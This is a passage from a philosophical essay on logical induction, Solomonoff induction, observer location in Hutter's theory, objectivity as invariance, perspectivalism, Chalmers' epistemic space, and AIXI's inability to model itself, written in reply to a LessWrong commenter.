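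A trader is a program that looks at the prices and places orders. It is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. To value what a trader holds on day n, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits both the list so far, D_n, and the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". They call each such labelling a world, W. If T_i stands for the trader's orders on day i, including the cash paid or received, its possible values over time are

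$$\{\,W(T_1 + T_2 + \cdots + T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \,\}$$

The trader exploits the reasoner if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the trader risks a limited amount for unlimited gains. A logical inductor is a reasoner with computable prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader who buys one share a day loses at most 50 cents for each day before the proof appears on the list. From then on every share is worth $1 in every remaining world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

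Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. The Peano axioms don't settle Gödel's sentence G. If G costs 20 cents and "not G" costs 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents, and in every world exactly one of them is worth $1. A trader who does this every day exploits the reasoner without having any view about G.

The logical induction criterion is weaker than immunity to Dutch books, because it considers only bookmakers that are efficient programs and allows them a limited profit. For example, someone who knows one more digit of π than a logical inductor can win some money from it.

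### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such list of theorems. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put all efficient traders in a list. On day n, consider the first n of them.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. Scale down the copy's orders so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any world that the list of theorems still allows.
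3. Add up the orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(-k-b).
4. Search for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^(-n) dollars in any world.

The combined gain can never reach $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never does. If an efficient trader could exploit these prices, some copy of it with a large enough budget would also make unlimited gains, and the combined order would receive a fixed fraction of them. All the other copies together can lose at most $2, after their budgets are multiplied by their weights. The combined gain would then have no limit, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

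Step 4 works only if suitable prices exist. Garrabrant and colleagues ensure this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys a sentence at 40 cents and sells it at 60 must then do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once.

The sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" shows what could go wrong. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise the share is worth nothing. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which trade stops. There is such a price if traders' orders must change continuously with the price. If we write a sentence like this for every day, the prices approach 50 cents, a probability of one half. Putnam's diagonal argument describes the same situation,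 because each new bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A logical inductor can't predict these sentences on the day either, but it learns which were true when the proofs appear.

### Theorems before their proofs

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, as the trader did with Anna's tickets in the rational number example. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, so the price of every theorem approaches $1 and the price of every disprovable sentence approaches $0.

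A reasoner could easily achieve this much by pricing every sentence at zero and changing the price to $1 when a proof arrives. But a logical inductor also has to recognize patterns early. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. For each input n, the only proof is to run the program, which takes 2^n days. The list of theorems reaches input 10 only on day 1,024, and input 40 only after about three billion years. Even so, the inductor's price on day n for "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows.

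The proof uses a trader that buys one share whenever today's sentence costs less than 99 cents, waits until that sentence is proved, and then looks for another cheap one. It makes at least a cent each time and never has more than one share at risk. If it kept finding cheap sentences forever, it would exploit the reasoner. The same argument works for any margin below $1, and for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

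If the digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents, which represents a probability of 0.1. Hacking left Anna free to give such claims a probability of 0.9, but a logical inductor can't do so in the long run.

An undecidable sentence like G settles at a price strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose its price fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25, a third for less than 12.5, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but its number of shares would grow without limit. No proof ever rules out the worlds in which G is true, so the trader's possible gains would also have no limit. The same strategy applied to "not G" prevents the price of G from rising to $1.

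A logical inductor therefore never becomes certain of G, although G is true. It learns not to expect, on day n, a proof of G within n steps or any other limit computable from n, but it always gives some probability to a proof being found eventually. Gaifman's condition would make it certain of G, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both satisfy that condition and be coherent in the limit.

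Logical inductors can learn about the world as well as about arithmetic. If we add sentences that are independent of the axioms, such as "the first bit from the camera is a 1", the limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's universal prior, but not vice versa. Conditioning the limiting prices on past observations therefore gives predictions whose total log loss exceeds a Solomonoff learner's by at most a fixed number of bits. But the limiting prices, like the Solomonoff learner's predictions, are uncomputable, so a reasoner can use only the daily prices.

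No computable formula gives, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. If there were one, we could determine whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price outside some margin after the day given for that margin. One or the other would always turn up, but no program can determine, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem.

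A logical inductor can set every price to zero on day 23 and remain a logical inductor, because finitely many days of bad prices can't give a trader unlimited gains.

### What the choice of traders can change

Two programmers can list the traders in different orders, or give them different weights, and both will have built a logical inductor. Suppose that only two traders are interested in some unproved sentence, and ignore their budgets. When the price is p, the first orders 0.9 − p shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. The second orders 0.3 − p. If their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, trade balances when

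$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - p) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.3 - p) = 0$$

which gives a price of 70 cents. If they swap places on the list, the price is 50 cents. A proof or disproof would eventually remove the difference.

G will never be proved or disproved, so the difference can last forever. Suppose we give the algorithm one more trader, which has $100 and buys G whenever the price is below 90 cents. The other traders can lose at most $2 between them, and the whole group can't gain more than $1, so the new trader can gain at most $3 in a world where G is true. It gains at least 10 cents per share there, so it never buys more than 30 shares and never runs out of money. If the price settled below 90 cents, the trader would keep buying forever, so the price must settle at 90 cents or more. Another programmer could instead add a trader that sells G above 10 cents, and the price would settle at 10 cents or less.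 Both programs would still be logical inductors, since a single trader with a limited budget can't offset another trader's unlimited gains.

| Sentences | What all logical inductors for the same axioms agree on | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem, or a sentence that the axioms refute | The price approaches $1 or $0 | The price on any given day |
| A sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down | The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 | How many early theorems are underpriced |
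| "The nth digit of π is a 7", if the digits are hard to predict | The price on day n approaches 10 cents | The prices for early digits |
| An undecidable sentence such as G | The price settles strictly between $0 and $1 | Where it settles |

An objectivist can take some encouragement from this table. Reasoners who start with very different weights end up agreeing about everything the axioms prove or refute, even if their starting points don't satisfy the Blackwell-Dubins condition. But they agree because they all receive the same list of theorems. A reasoner whose list came from different axioms could approach certainty about different sentences. Even reasoners who agree about what the axioms prove may not agree about all of arithmetic, since two logical inductors can hold opposite views about G forever.

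A permissivist can therefore accept logical induction. It drops the assumption that a reasoner knows all of mathematics from the start, but the reasoner still has a prior, which now weights traders instead of hypotheses. Logical induction does not support subjectivism about facts. Each price is for a share that pays out if a sentence is true, and the proofs that rule out worlds are the same for every reader.

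Logical induction also helps only a little in explaining why Mercury's orbit still supports general relativity. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it solves the problem of old evidence in a weak sense, because a logical inductor keeps getting better at finding patterns in data it has already seen. But it finds them by trying every efficient trader in turn, which explains little about how a scientist comes up with a theory. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors use old evidence at all.

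One could try to explain the continuing support by asking how confident the astronomer would be if general relativity had not implied the 43 arcseconds, but that supposes something mathematically impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the similar question of what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993, before anyone had proved the theorem, a mathematician could have given a sensible answer about elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, ordinary logic lets us infer anything from the assumption that it is false, including that 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor would give the sensible answer.

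### Approximating an ideal that nobody can reach

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and no program can compute perfect coherence or Solomonoff's predictions at all. This raises a fair question about what such ideals have to do with anyone's knowledge.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends them in a 2021 paper, "Why Ideal Epistemology?". She distinguishes norms that most people can meet most of the time from norms of pure rationality, which take no account of human limits. Sterkenburg describes the second kind as robust norms that no bounded reasoner could satisfy but that could still serve as an ideal to approximate. On this view, Anna can't be certain of every theorem, but that is no objection to the ideal, just as geometry can study perfect circles that nobody can draw.

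Solomonoff took a similar view of his own theory and wrote in 1997 that it could be "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction. Running the programs for longer brings an approximation closer to the original definition, so it seems clear what it means for one method to be nearer to the ideal than another.

But as Sterkenburg objects, every computable method approximates Solomonoff induction on some universal machine. For the gambler's rule, we can build a machine that runs the rule immediately if its input starts with a 1. Otherwise, it waits a billion steps and then runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program. The machine is universal because it can still run every program. But if we stop each program after a million steps, only the gambler's rule has produced any output, so the approximation makes exactly his predictions. He can then claim to be following Solomonoff induction as far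 as his resources allow.

A defender can answer that the reasoner should raise the limit. After a billion steps he would have to take other hypotheses into account, and a long enough run of heads would count against his rule. Sterkenburg thinks this reduces the advice to including as many hypotheses as possible, which hardly requires the theory. Putnam's argument and Neth's dilemma also still apply to any approximation someone can actually use.

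The dispute now matters in practice because some researchers use Solomonoff's theory to explain why large neural networks learn so well. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute simple yes-or-no functions. They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's frequency was roughly proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of its description under a common file-compression method. They saw a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's prior and suggested exploring it further.

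Sterkenburg, writing in March 2026, accepts that the finding may be important but doubts that Solomonoff's theory adds to it. A standard compression method gives some patterns short descriptions and others long ones, so the networks have one particular bias. He would ask which kinds of data suit that bias. Calling this bias a stand-in for *the* universal prior suggests there is only one such prior and that its optimality carries over to the networks.

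His objection seems right about Solomonoff's prior, but it is much weaker against logical omniscience. The advice to approximate Solomonoff is weak largely because there are infinitely many universal priors, and moving closer to one can mean moving away from another. Theorems have only one target, probability 1, so if Anna raises her probability for a theorem from 0.5 to 0.99, she gets closer to the ideal whatever her prior is. Carr's defence is therefore also stronger for logic than for prediction, although even in logic Anna can't use the ideal to decide which theorems are worth her time.

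*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raises the opposite possibility, that Solomonoff induction only approximates rational thought but works well enough. Logical induction gives this some support, since its limiting prices dominate the universal prior but not vice versa.

Logical induction is also open to a version of Sterkenburg's objection. Finitely many bad days don't matter, so any prices a reasoner has set up to today could be the start of a logical inductor, and nobody can fail the criterion by a particular date. But the criterion does exclude many computable methods if we consider how they would continue. The reasoner who prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day fails it, and so does a mathematician who always prices every sentence at zero until she has seen a proof.

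## Are physical laws a special case of possible epistemic situations?

Physical laws, unlike theorems, could have been different, and could even have differed from person to person. The LessWrong commenter relies on this when treating objective laws as one special case among all possible epistemic situations. But a person can't use a description of the world, laws included, to predict what she will see unless she also knows where in the world she is.

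### The two gods

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither god knows which of the two he is, so neither can say what he is about to throw. More facts about the world wouldn't help, because they already know them all.

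Like Stalnaker, Lewis took a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, so it holds for everyone in a world or for no one in it. "The god on the tallest mountain throws manna" holds for both gods. "I live on the tallest mountain" holds for only one of them, so it isn't a proposition in this sense. Lewis analysed it as a property that the god ascribes to himself. He thought all beliefs work this way. For example, to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

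Lewis also borrowed a more ordinary case from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still doesn't know who or where he is. The books can help him only if he combines them with what he sees around him. If he concludes from them that exactly one person in the world is looking at a scene like this, and that this person is Lingens in aisle five, he can infer that he is Lingens and that he is in aisle five.

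Some philosophers think that such cases are only examples of a puzzle raised by the logician Gottlob Frege. A woman may believe that the morning star is a planet and doubt that the evening star is one, because she doesn't know that they are the same object. Torre and Weber reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information can resolve Frege's kind of puzzle but not the gods' kind. An astronomer can tell the woman that both stars are Venus, but a god can't learn which one he is just from additions to his description of the world.

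The example of the two gods therefore supports the claim that a learner ultimately weighs first-person hypotheses, but not subjectivism about facts, because the gods live in one world and agree on every fact about it.

### A world and a place in it

Hutter puts the missing information into the hypothesis. His complete theory consists of two programs. The first, q, generates a record u of a whole universe. The second, s, reads u and extracts the observations o of one observer, such as the images from a particular camera:

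$$U(q) = u, \qquad U(s,u) = o$$

A pair is acceptable only if o matches everything the observer has seen. Among the acceptable pairs, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length, Length(q) + Length(s). Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, connects this rule to Solomonoff's prior by giving the pair the usual weight for a single program of that length. Each bit used in s to locate the observer then lowers the pair's weight as much as a bit used in q to describe the physics.

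Hutter uses the total length to explain why people were right to accept larger and larger universes, and where they should stop. A young child believes that she is the centre of the world, so she needs no bits to locate herself. But her theory may predict other people badly. Suppose she knows that she always comes down after jumping, but gives anyone else an even chance of floating away. Watching 200 people jump then adds 200 bits to her log loss. If she accepts that everyone comes down, she avoids this loss and needs only 33 bits to locate herself among seven billion people.

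The move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred model involved a similar trade-off. The Sun-centred model is simpler, but astronomers see the planets from the Earth, so s has to convert positions around the Sun into directions in the sky. If the Earth-centred program took 5,000 bits and the Sun-centred one 3,000, the Sun-centred model would have the smaller total as long as the conversion added fewer than 2,000 bits. Hutter also adds to each theory's total for the bits of data that it gets wrong, which counts further against the Earth-centred model.

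Modern astronomy has increased the information needed to locate an observer, but only slightly. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed. If we number them by age, 75 bits identify the Sun. Another 3 bits identify the Earth among the eight planets, and 33 identify a person. The total is 111 bits, or about 14 characters of text. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 characters, or perhaps a tenth of that with better coding. Even on the lower figure, the observer's location adds less than 1 per cent to the program's length.

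Leuenberger applies the same reasoning to minds. He cites an estimate that a human brain can store at least a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits). A randomly assembled state of that size would take about as many bits to describe. A state that a real person was once in has a far shorter description, because we can give the laws of the universe and then say where to look. This assumes that the universe is deterministic. If quantum events are truly random, the theory must also encode the random outcomes that show up in the observer's record, which Hutter expects to take a huge number of bits.

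Theories of still larger universes begin to lose predictive power. In a theory by the physicist Lee Smolin, every black hole produces a new universe with its own properties. The theory explains why a universe like ours exists somewhere, but it can't predict much about our universe until we specify which one is ours. Hutter considers a multiverse that contains the output of every program. A short program can generate it by running all the others a little at a time. But to find our universe in it, s has to include a program for our universe, so the total length is slightly greater than for an ordinary theory.

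Hutter's string of binary whole numbers is the extreme case, because a very short program generates it and it contains every finite pattern. If Anna's record is a million bits long, the address of a place where it occurs in the string is generally about a million bits long too, so she could just as well write down the record itself. In the long run, a 0 follows her record as often as a 1 does, and the addresses for the two continuations are about equally long, so the theory gives her no reason to expect one bit over the other. She could shorten the address if her record had a pattern, but then her predictions would come from the pattern.

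### The Minecraft server

We can calculate how many extra bits unequal laws require in the same way, using the commenter's example of a Minecraft server with administrators. Suppose the server has 1,024 players, including Anna, so specifying her takes 10 bits. Suppose also that the basic rules take 5,000 bits and a clause giving administrators special powers takes another 30.

| Bits needed for | Same rules for everyone | Special powers for administrators |
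|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Clause about administrators | 0 | 30 |
| Which player Anna is | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 5,010 | 5,040 |

The uniform rules start out 2^30 (about a billion) times more probable. The 10 bits for Anna's identity don't affect these odds, because both theories need them.

Another player types a command, and gravity on the server switches off. If the uniform rules made this impossible, a single observation eliminates them, however large their lead was. If they allowed for rare faults, it takes more observations to overcome their lead. Hutter scores theories that involve chance by adding their log loss to the two lengths. Each fault with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits to the total for the uniform rules. Suppose an administrator announces each change in advance, so that the administrators' theory predicts them all. The two theories are level after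 three changes, and the administrators' theory is ahead by 1,024 to 1 after four.

Anna can't yet be sure that the rules treat players differently, because anyone might be able to switch off gravity by typing the command. She can test this by typing it herself. Suppose she knows that four of the 1,024 players are administrators, but has forgotten whether she is one. Her probability that the command will work is then 4/1,024, or 1/256. She is in much the same position as Lewis's gods, since she knows the rules for everyone but not which of them apply to her.

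Laws that vary from place to place work similarly. If gravity were weaker in one of about a million regions of the map, a theory would need 20 bits to specify the region, plus a few more to describe the difference.

The commenter is right that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the laws of physics treat everyone alike. A hypothesis can include any computable difference between people or places, and the only penalty is that its prior weight halves for each bit needed to describe the difference. The number of bits depends on the universal machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for administrators, the clause about them might take only 5 bits, so the uniform rules would start out just 32 times more probable than the rules with that clause.

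### The same from every standpoint

Unequal laws don't make facts subjective, however. "Administrators can change the rules and ordinary players can't" is true on this server no matter who considers it. By Lewis's test it is a proposition, since it holds for all the inhabitants of a world or for none of them. The truth of "I am an administrator" does depend on the speaker, but so does the truth of "I am player 7", even on a server where everyone has the same powers. Similarly, an electric field pushes electrons and protons in opposite directions, but this doesn't make electromagnetism subjective.

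Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, calls a judgement subjective if its truth depends on a point of view. Whether the salt is to the right of the pepper depends on where you sit at the table. Whether a footballer is off-side depends only on the positions of the players, and a referee can get it wrong. People did invent the off-side rule, and Dasgupta counts this as a second way in which a judgement can reflect us. The server's rules are like the off-side rule in both respects. (Dasgupta doubts that anything is objective in the end, but for a different reason. He argues that objectivity would require norms that cannot be reduced to natural facts, and he doesn't believe in such norms.)

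The mathematician Hermann Weyl proposed a more exact test. According to *Weyl's search for a difference between 'physical' and 'mathematical' automorphisms* (2015), he interpreted objectivity in mathematics as invariance under automorphisms, which are transformations of a structure that preserve all its basic relations. In Euclidean geometry these include enlarging everything by the same factor, so a triangle's angles are objective and its absolute size is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Hermann Weyl* describes his analogy in which objects correspond to points on a plane, subjects correspond to coordinate systems, and an object's appearance to a subject corresponds to a point's coordinates.

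Under Weyl's test, unequal laws add to the objective facts about a world. If the server's rules are uniform, we can swap any two players without changing the rules, so nothing in the rules distinguishes one player from another. If some players are administrators, we can swap two administrators or two ordinary players, but not an administrator with an ordinary player. The difference between administrators and ordinary players survives every permitted swap, so it is objective.

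Weyl warned against applying the mathematical definition directly to nature, because nobody gives us the axioms or basic relations of real space. We have to discover which transformations preserve them. On the server, Anna likewise could learn only from experience whether administrators existed.

Special relativity is the standard example from physics. Suppose a train passes a platform at 60 per cent of the speed of light. Passengers measure its length as 100 metres, and for them, lamps at its two ends flash at the same moment.

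| | Measured on the train | Measured from the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the train | 100 m | 80 m |
| Distance between the flashes | 100 m | 125 m |
| Time between the flashes | 0 | 250 nanoseconds |
| Distance that light travels in that time | 0 | 75 m |
| Interval squared | 100² − 0² = 10,000 m² | 125² − 75² = 10,000 m² |

Observers disagree about the train's length, the distance and time between the flashes, and even whether the flashes happened at the same time. But if each observer squares the distance between the flashes and subtracts the square of the distance light travels in the time between them, they all get 10,000 square metres. The square root, 100 metres, is called the interval. Passengers and people on the platform can also agree that the train measures 100 metres in one frame of reference and 80 in the other, so its length isn't a matter of opinion either.

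The philosopher Robert Nozick extended this idea beyond mathematics and physics in his 2001 book *Invariances*, where he defined an objective fact as one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. A review in The New York Review of Books raises the question of how this relates to the more familiar idea that objective facts are publicly accessible. In *Objectivity as Independence*, Reutlinger (2021) objects that Nozick's definition counts too many things as objective. Reutlinger's political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, but that doesn't make them objective. He concludes that we have to specify what varies. In his own account, scientific evidence is objective relative to a range of scientists and methods if they would all have obtained the same result and nobody has evidence to the contrary.

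We are asking whether the truth about the laws varies with the observer, so we should vary the observer. By that standard, the rule about administrators is as objective as the interval.

### Facts and perspectives

In relativity, physicists can describe the whole of spacetime without adopting any observer's frame of reference. Quantum mechanics has made some of them doubt that such a neutral description always exists. Their main example is a thought experiment by Eugene Wigner. Alice measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory and sees a definite result. Bob, who is outside, uses quantum mechanics to describe the whole laboratory and calculates that Alice and the particle are in a superposition of all the possible results. If quantum mechanics applies to the whole laboratory, Bob's later measurements will fit the superposition, so he isn't just ignorant of what Alice saw. Some physicists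 infer that the result is a fact relative to Alice but not to Bob.

Adlam's *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism* distinguishes two versions of this view. On the strong version, every physical fact holds only relative to a perspective. On the moderate version, facts that an observer could experience directly are relative to a perspective, but some more abstract facts are not. Adlam defends the moderate version. Even the puzzle about Alice and Bob assumes one fact that holds independently of perspective, namely that Alice's and Bob's observations both follow the laws of quantum mechanics. Scientists also need to compare their observations, and it is hard to see how they could if no fact connected their perspectives.

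Humility about how little of reality anyone can know attracts some people to the strong version. Adlam replies that the strong version makes this humility impossible to express. The claim "some features of reality lie beyond my perspective" can't be a fact within my perspective, since it is about what lies outside that perspective. It could be a fact within Bea's perspective only if hers had access to mine, and that connection would be a fact that belongs to no perspective.

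Defenders of the strong version reject the demand for a connection. *Tractatus Quanticum* (2025) holds that every fact is a fact from some perspective, and that it makes no sense to ask about a reality independent of all perspectives. *Relational Observables and Physical Perspectivalism in General Relativity* (2024) describes a similar position, the "View from Everywhere", on which the situation relative to each frame is complete in itself. This may be consistent, but *Tractatus Quanticum* also claims that no perspective is privileged, and it's unclear from which perspective that claim is supposed to be true.

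Adlam's argument seems persuasive, but subjectivists about facts would gain little even if it failed. *Tractatus Quanticum* does not associate perspectives with minds, and in several of the theories Adlam discusses, any physical system, including a clock or an atom, can have one. Facts relative to an atom don't depend on what anybody believes or has observed.

### Representing laws and reducing them

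When someone calls objective laws a special case of epistemic situations, they might only mean that a learner can represent such laws. Anna's hypotheses include some on which the same laws hold for everyone and some on which they don't. Solomonoff induction can also represent such laws if they are computable, and Hutter could agree with this claim. But the speaker might instead mean that the laws are nothing more than facts about Anna's situation. That doesn't follow from the first claim. Anna's map of the city represents a river, but the river's existence is not a fact about her or her map.

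Adlam makes a related distinction between views about what we can know and views about what exists. Some positivists reject this distinction, and so do idealists, who think that thought is the basis of reality. A subjectivist who wants to reduce the laws to facts about Anna could adopt one of these philosophies, but would have to add it to the formalism.

Hutter's two programs show why. The program q contains the laws and doesn't depend on which observer we choose. It generates the same universe whether or not we run s afterwards, but s needs q's output as its input. We can get Bea's observations from the same q by changing the 33 bits in s that pick out Anna. Hutter therefore calls q objective knowledge and s subjective knowledge, and he lists an objective world among his assumptions.

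The subjectivist's best reply is that Hutter chose to make this division between q and s. Solomonoff's prior weights a program by its total length, and evidence can test only what the program prints. Anna's predictions are the same whether part of the program describes a real world or just compresses her record efficiently. Hutter himself starts with a string of bits as the only observation and calls everything built on it "imagination". Even if Anna uses q to predict what Bea will report, she checks the prediction against the report as it appears in her own record. So Anna can use the laws of physics without believing in a world that obeys them, much as de Finetti could use the mathematics of unknown chances without believing in chances.

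This reply works against anyone who thinks that Solomonoff induction proves that an objective world exists. But if Anna's predictions don't depend on whether q describes a real world, their success can't show that q doesn't describe one. The subjectivist can't appeal to Occam's razor either, at least in Solomonoff's form, because it compares the lengths of programs, and the person who believes in the world uses the same program as the person who believes only in Anna's record.

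Hutter tentatively suggests an argument in the other direction. If the shortest pair of programs has a non-trivial q, this could be evidence for an objective reality. A subjectivist would then have to explain why the best way to compress one person's private record is to simulate a universe with billions of other people in it. Markus Müller has tried to do roughly this with a theory that starts from first-person probabilities alone.

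## Can one formalism cover every possible epistemic situation?

A theory that starts from first-person probabilities needs a collection of possibilities to assign them to, and ordinary probability theory requires that collection to be a set. The LessWrong commenter assumes that the ideal formalisms can handle every possible epistemic situation, but calls these situations a proper class, meaning a collection too large to be a set. Solomonoff induction and AIXI also leave out many possibilities that would fit in a set. For example, the possibilities AIXI covers do not include AIXI itself.

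### Epistemic space

For all Anna knows, there may be life on Jupiter. In *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers defines a scenario as a maximally specific way things might be, and epistemic space as the space of all scenarios. If Anna knew nothing, she couldn't rule out any scenario. Learning that Jupiter is lifeless would let her rule out every scenario in which it has life.

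In the version Chalmers mainly uses, the space of scenarios excludes only what reasoning alone can rule out, however long the reasoning takes. For instance, no scenario contains a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. The space therefore suits a reasoner who may know nothing about the world but can follow any proof.

Chalmers constructs scenarios in two ways. In the first, a scenario is a possible world with a person and a time marked as its centre. Lewis's two gods live in the same world, but their scenarios differ because each marks a different god. Some cases need a further mark. Suppose Anna sees two spots that look identical, one on each side of a symmetrical view, and wonders whether "that one" is really red. A full description of the world might include one red spot and one blue spot without settling which she means, so the scenario has to mark one of her experiences too.

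The second construction builds scenarios from sentences. Some philosophers think the laws of nature could not have been different, so for them there is no possible world without gravity. But reasoning alone can't rule out such a world, so there should be a scenario for it. Chalmers imagines an ideal language that allows infinitely long sentences. A sentence in this language is epistemically complete if reasoning alone can't rule it out and it leaves no question open. A scenario is a group of complete sentences that all imply each other.

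Epistemic space is less subjective than its name suggests, because Anna and Bea start from the same scenarios, apart from those that mark a particular experience. What Anna knows determines which scenarios she has excluded.

### Too many possibilities for a set

If a universe has three particles, and each may or may not have some property, there are 2³ = 8 ways things might be. Reasoning alone puts no limit on the number of particles, so Chalmers lets it be any infinite number κ. There then seem to be 2^κ scenarios. Cantor proved that 2^κ is always greater than κ, even when κ is infinite. So whatever size we propose for the set of all scenarios, we can describe more scenarios than that. (If nothing distinguishes the particles from each other, the count is lower, but Chalmers argues that the conclusion still holds.)

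The philosopher David Kaplan published a related paradox about possible worlds in 1995. It consists of three plausible claims:

1. There are at least as many propositions as sets of worlds, because every set of worlds corresponds to the proposition that the actual world is one of them.
2. There are at least as many worlds as propositions, because for every proposition there could be a world in which somebody is thinking exactly that.
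3. There are more sets of worlds than worlds, because by Cantor's theorem any set has more subsets than members.

The first two claims imply that there are at least as many worlds as sets of worlds, which contradicts the third.

Lewis gave up the second claim and held that some of the propositions are ones nobody could think. Chalmers doubts that this works for scenarios, since reasoning alone doesn't rule out thinkers with infinitely complex minds. He gives up the third claim instead. Cantor's theorem applies only to sets, and Chalmers holds that the scenarios don't form one, just as there is no set of all sets.

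So the commenter seems to be right that there are too many epistemic situations to form a set. But Chalmers thinks that using proper classes instead changes nothing fundamental. If we allow collections of that size, we can also describe scenarios with that many independent parts, and there will be too many of those to form a proper class. He finds it simpler to say that there is no collection of all scenarios.

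### What probability can cover

The standard axioms begin with a set of possibilities and give probabilities to its subsets. If the scenarios don't form a set, Anna can't have a probability distribution over all of them.

Chalmers describes a smaller space that may be enough for people. It contains only the scenarios that we could describe with a list of finite sentences, possibly infinitely many, and it merges any two scenarios that no finite sentence distinguishes. This space is a set, and he thinks it covers every possibility a person can express and probably lets us fully specify the actual world. Contemporary physics seems to need only continuous functions on fairly well-behaved spaces, and a continuous function's values at the rational numbers determine its values everywhere else.

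Even in this smaller space, Anna can't give every scenario a positive probability. At most one scenario can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, at most three above 1/4, and so on. Every positive number is above one of these fractions, so we could list all the scenarios with positive probability by going through the fractions in turn. A collection that we can list this way is called countable. Cantor also proved that the possible results of an endless series of coin tosses are not countable, and each of them needs its own scenario. Anna must therefore give almost all of these scenarios probability zero.

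This need not prevent learning. Anna spread her probability evenly over a coin's possible chances, which also gave each exact chance probability zero, and she still learned to predict the tosses.

### What if nature is not computable?

Solomonoff induction gives positive weight to one hypothesis for each computable or semi-computable process. There are countably many of these hypotheses, because a program, which is a finite string of bits, specifies each process. Sterkenburg points out that restricting the hypotheses to computable processes is itself an inductive assumption. To call the method universal, we would have to believe that computable processes generate everything we could ever observe, but the statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, doesn't share the computational limits of statisticians.

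A defender could appeal to the physical Church–Turing thesis, here the claim that nature is computable. Sterkenburg finds this claim hard to evaluate. It also has the same problem as Özkural's physical reference machine, since we could only have learned it by induction.

Another defence requires no assumption about nature. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that we can't show in advance that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. The bound on log loss supports a version of this idea because it holds for every sequence, computable or not. Suppose the odd-numbered bits of a record are the digits of Omega and the even-numbered bits are all 0. No program can print this record, but a program can predict the 0s with certainty and give each of the other bits a probability of 1/2, which loses 500 bits on the first 1,000. A Solomonoff learner's loss exceeds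 this by at most a fixed amount, so it learns to predict the 0s even though the record as a whole is uncomputable.

Sterkenburg objects that people can use only computable methods, and by Putnam's diagonal argument a mixture of all computable methods isn't itself computable. We therefore can't use the mixture, even though it does about as well as any method we could use. If the method needn't be computable, he sees no reason to prefer a mixture over Solomonoff and Levin's longer list of hypotheses to a simple mixture of computable ones, whose assumption about the data seems more natural. His objection is fair, but it affects the claim that we have a method more than the claim about what an ideal learner could achieve.

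### An agent that leaves itself out

AIXI considers only environments that a program could at least approximate from below. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than that, so none of the environments it considers contains a working AIXI. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Running AIXItl takes about t × 2^l steps per cycle, so it is too slow to be one of the programs it considers.

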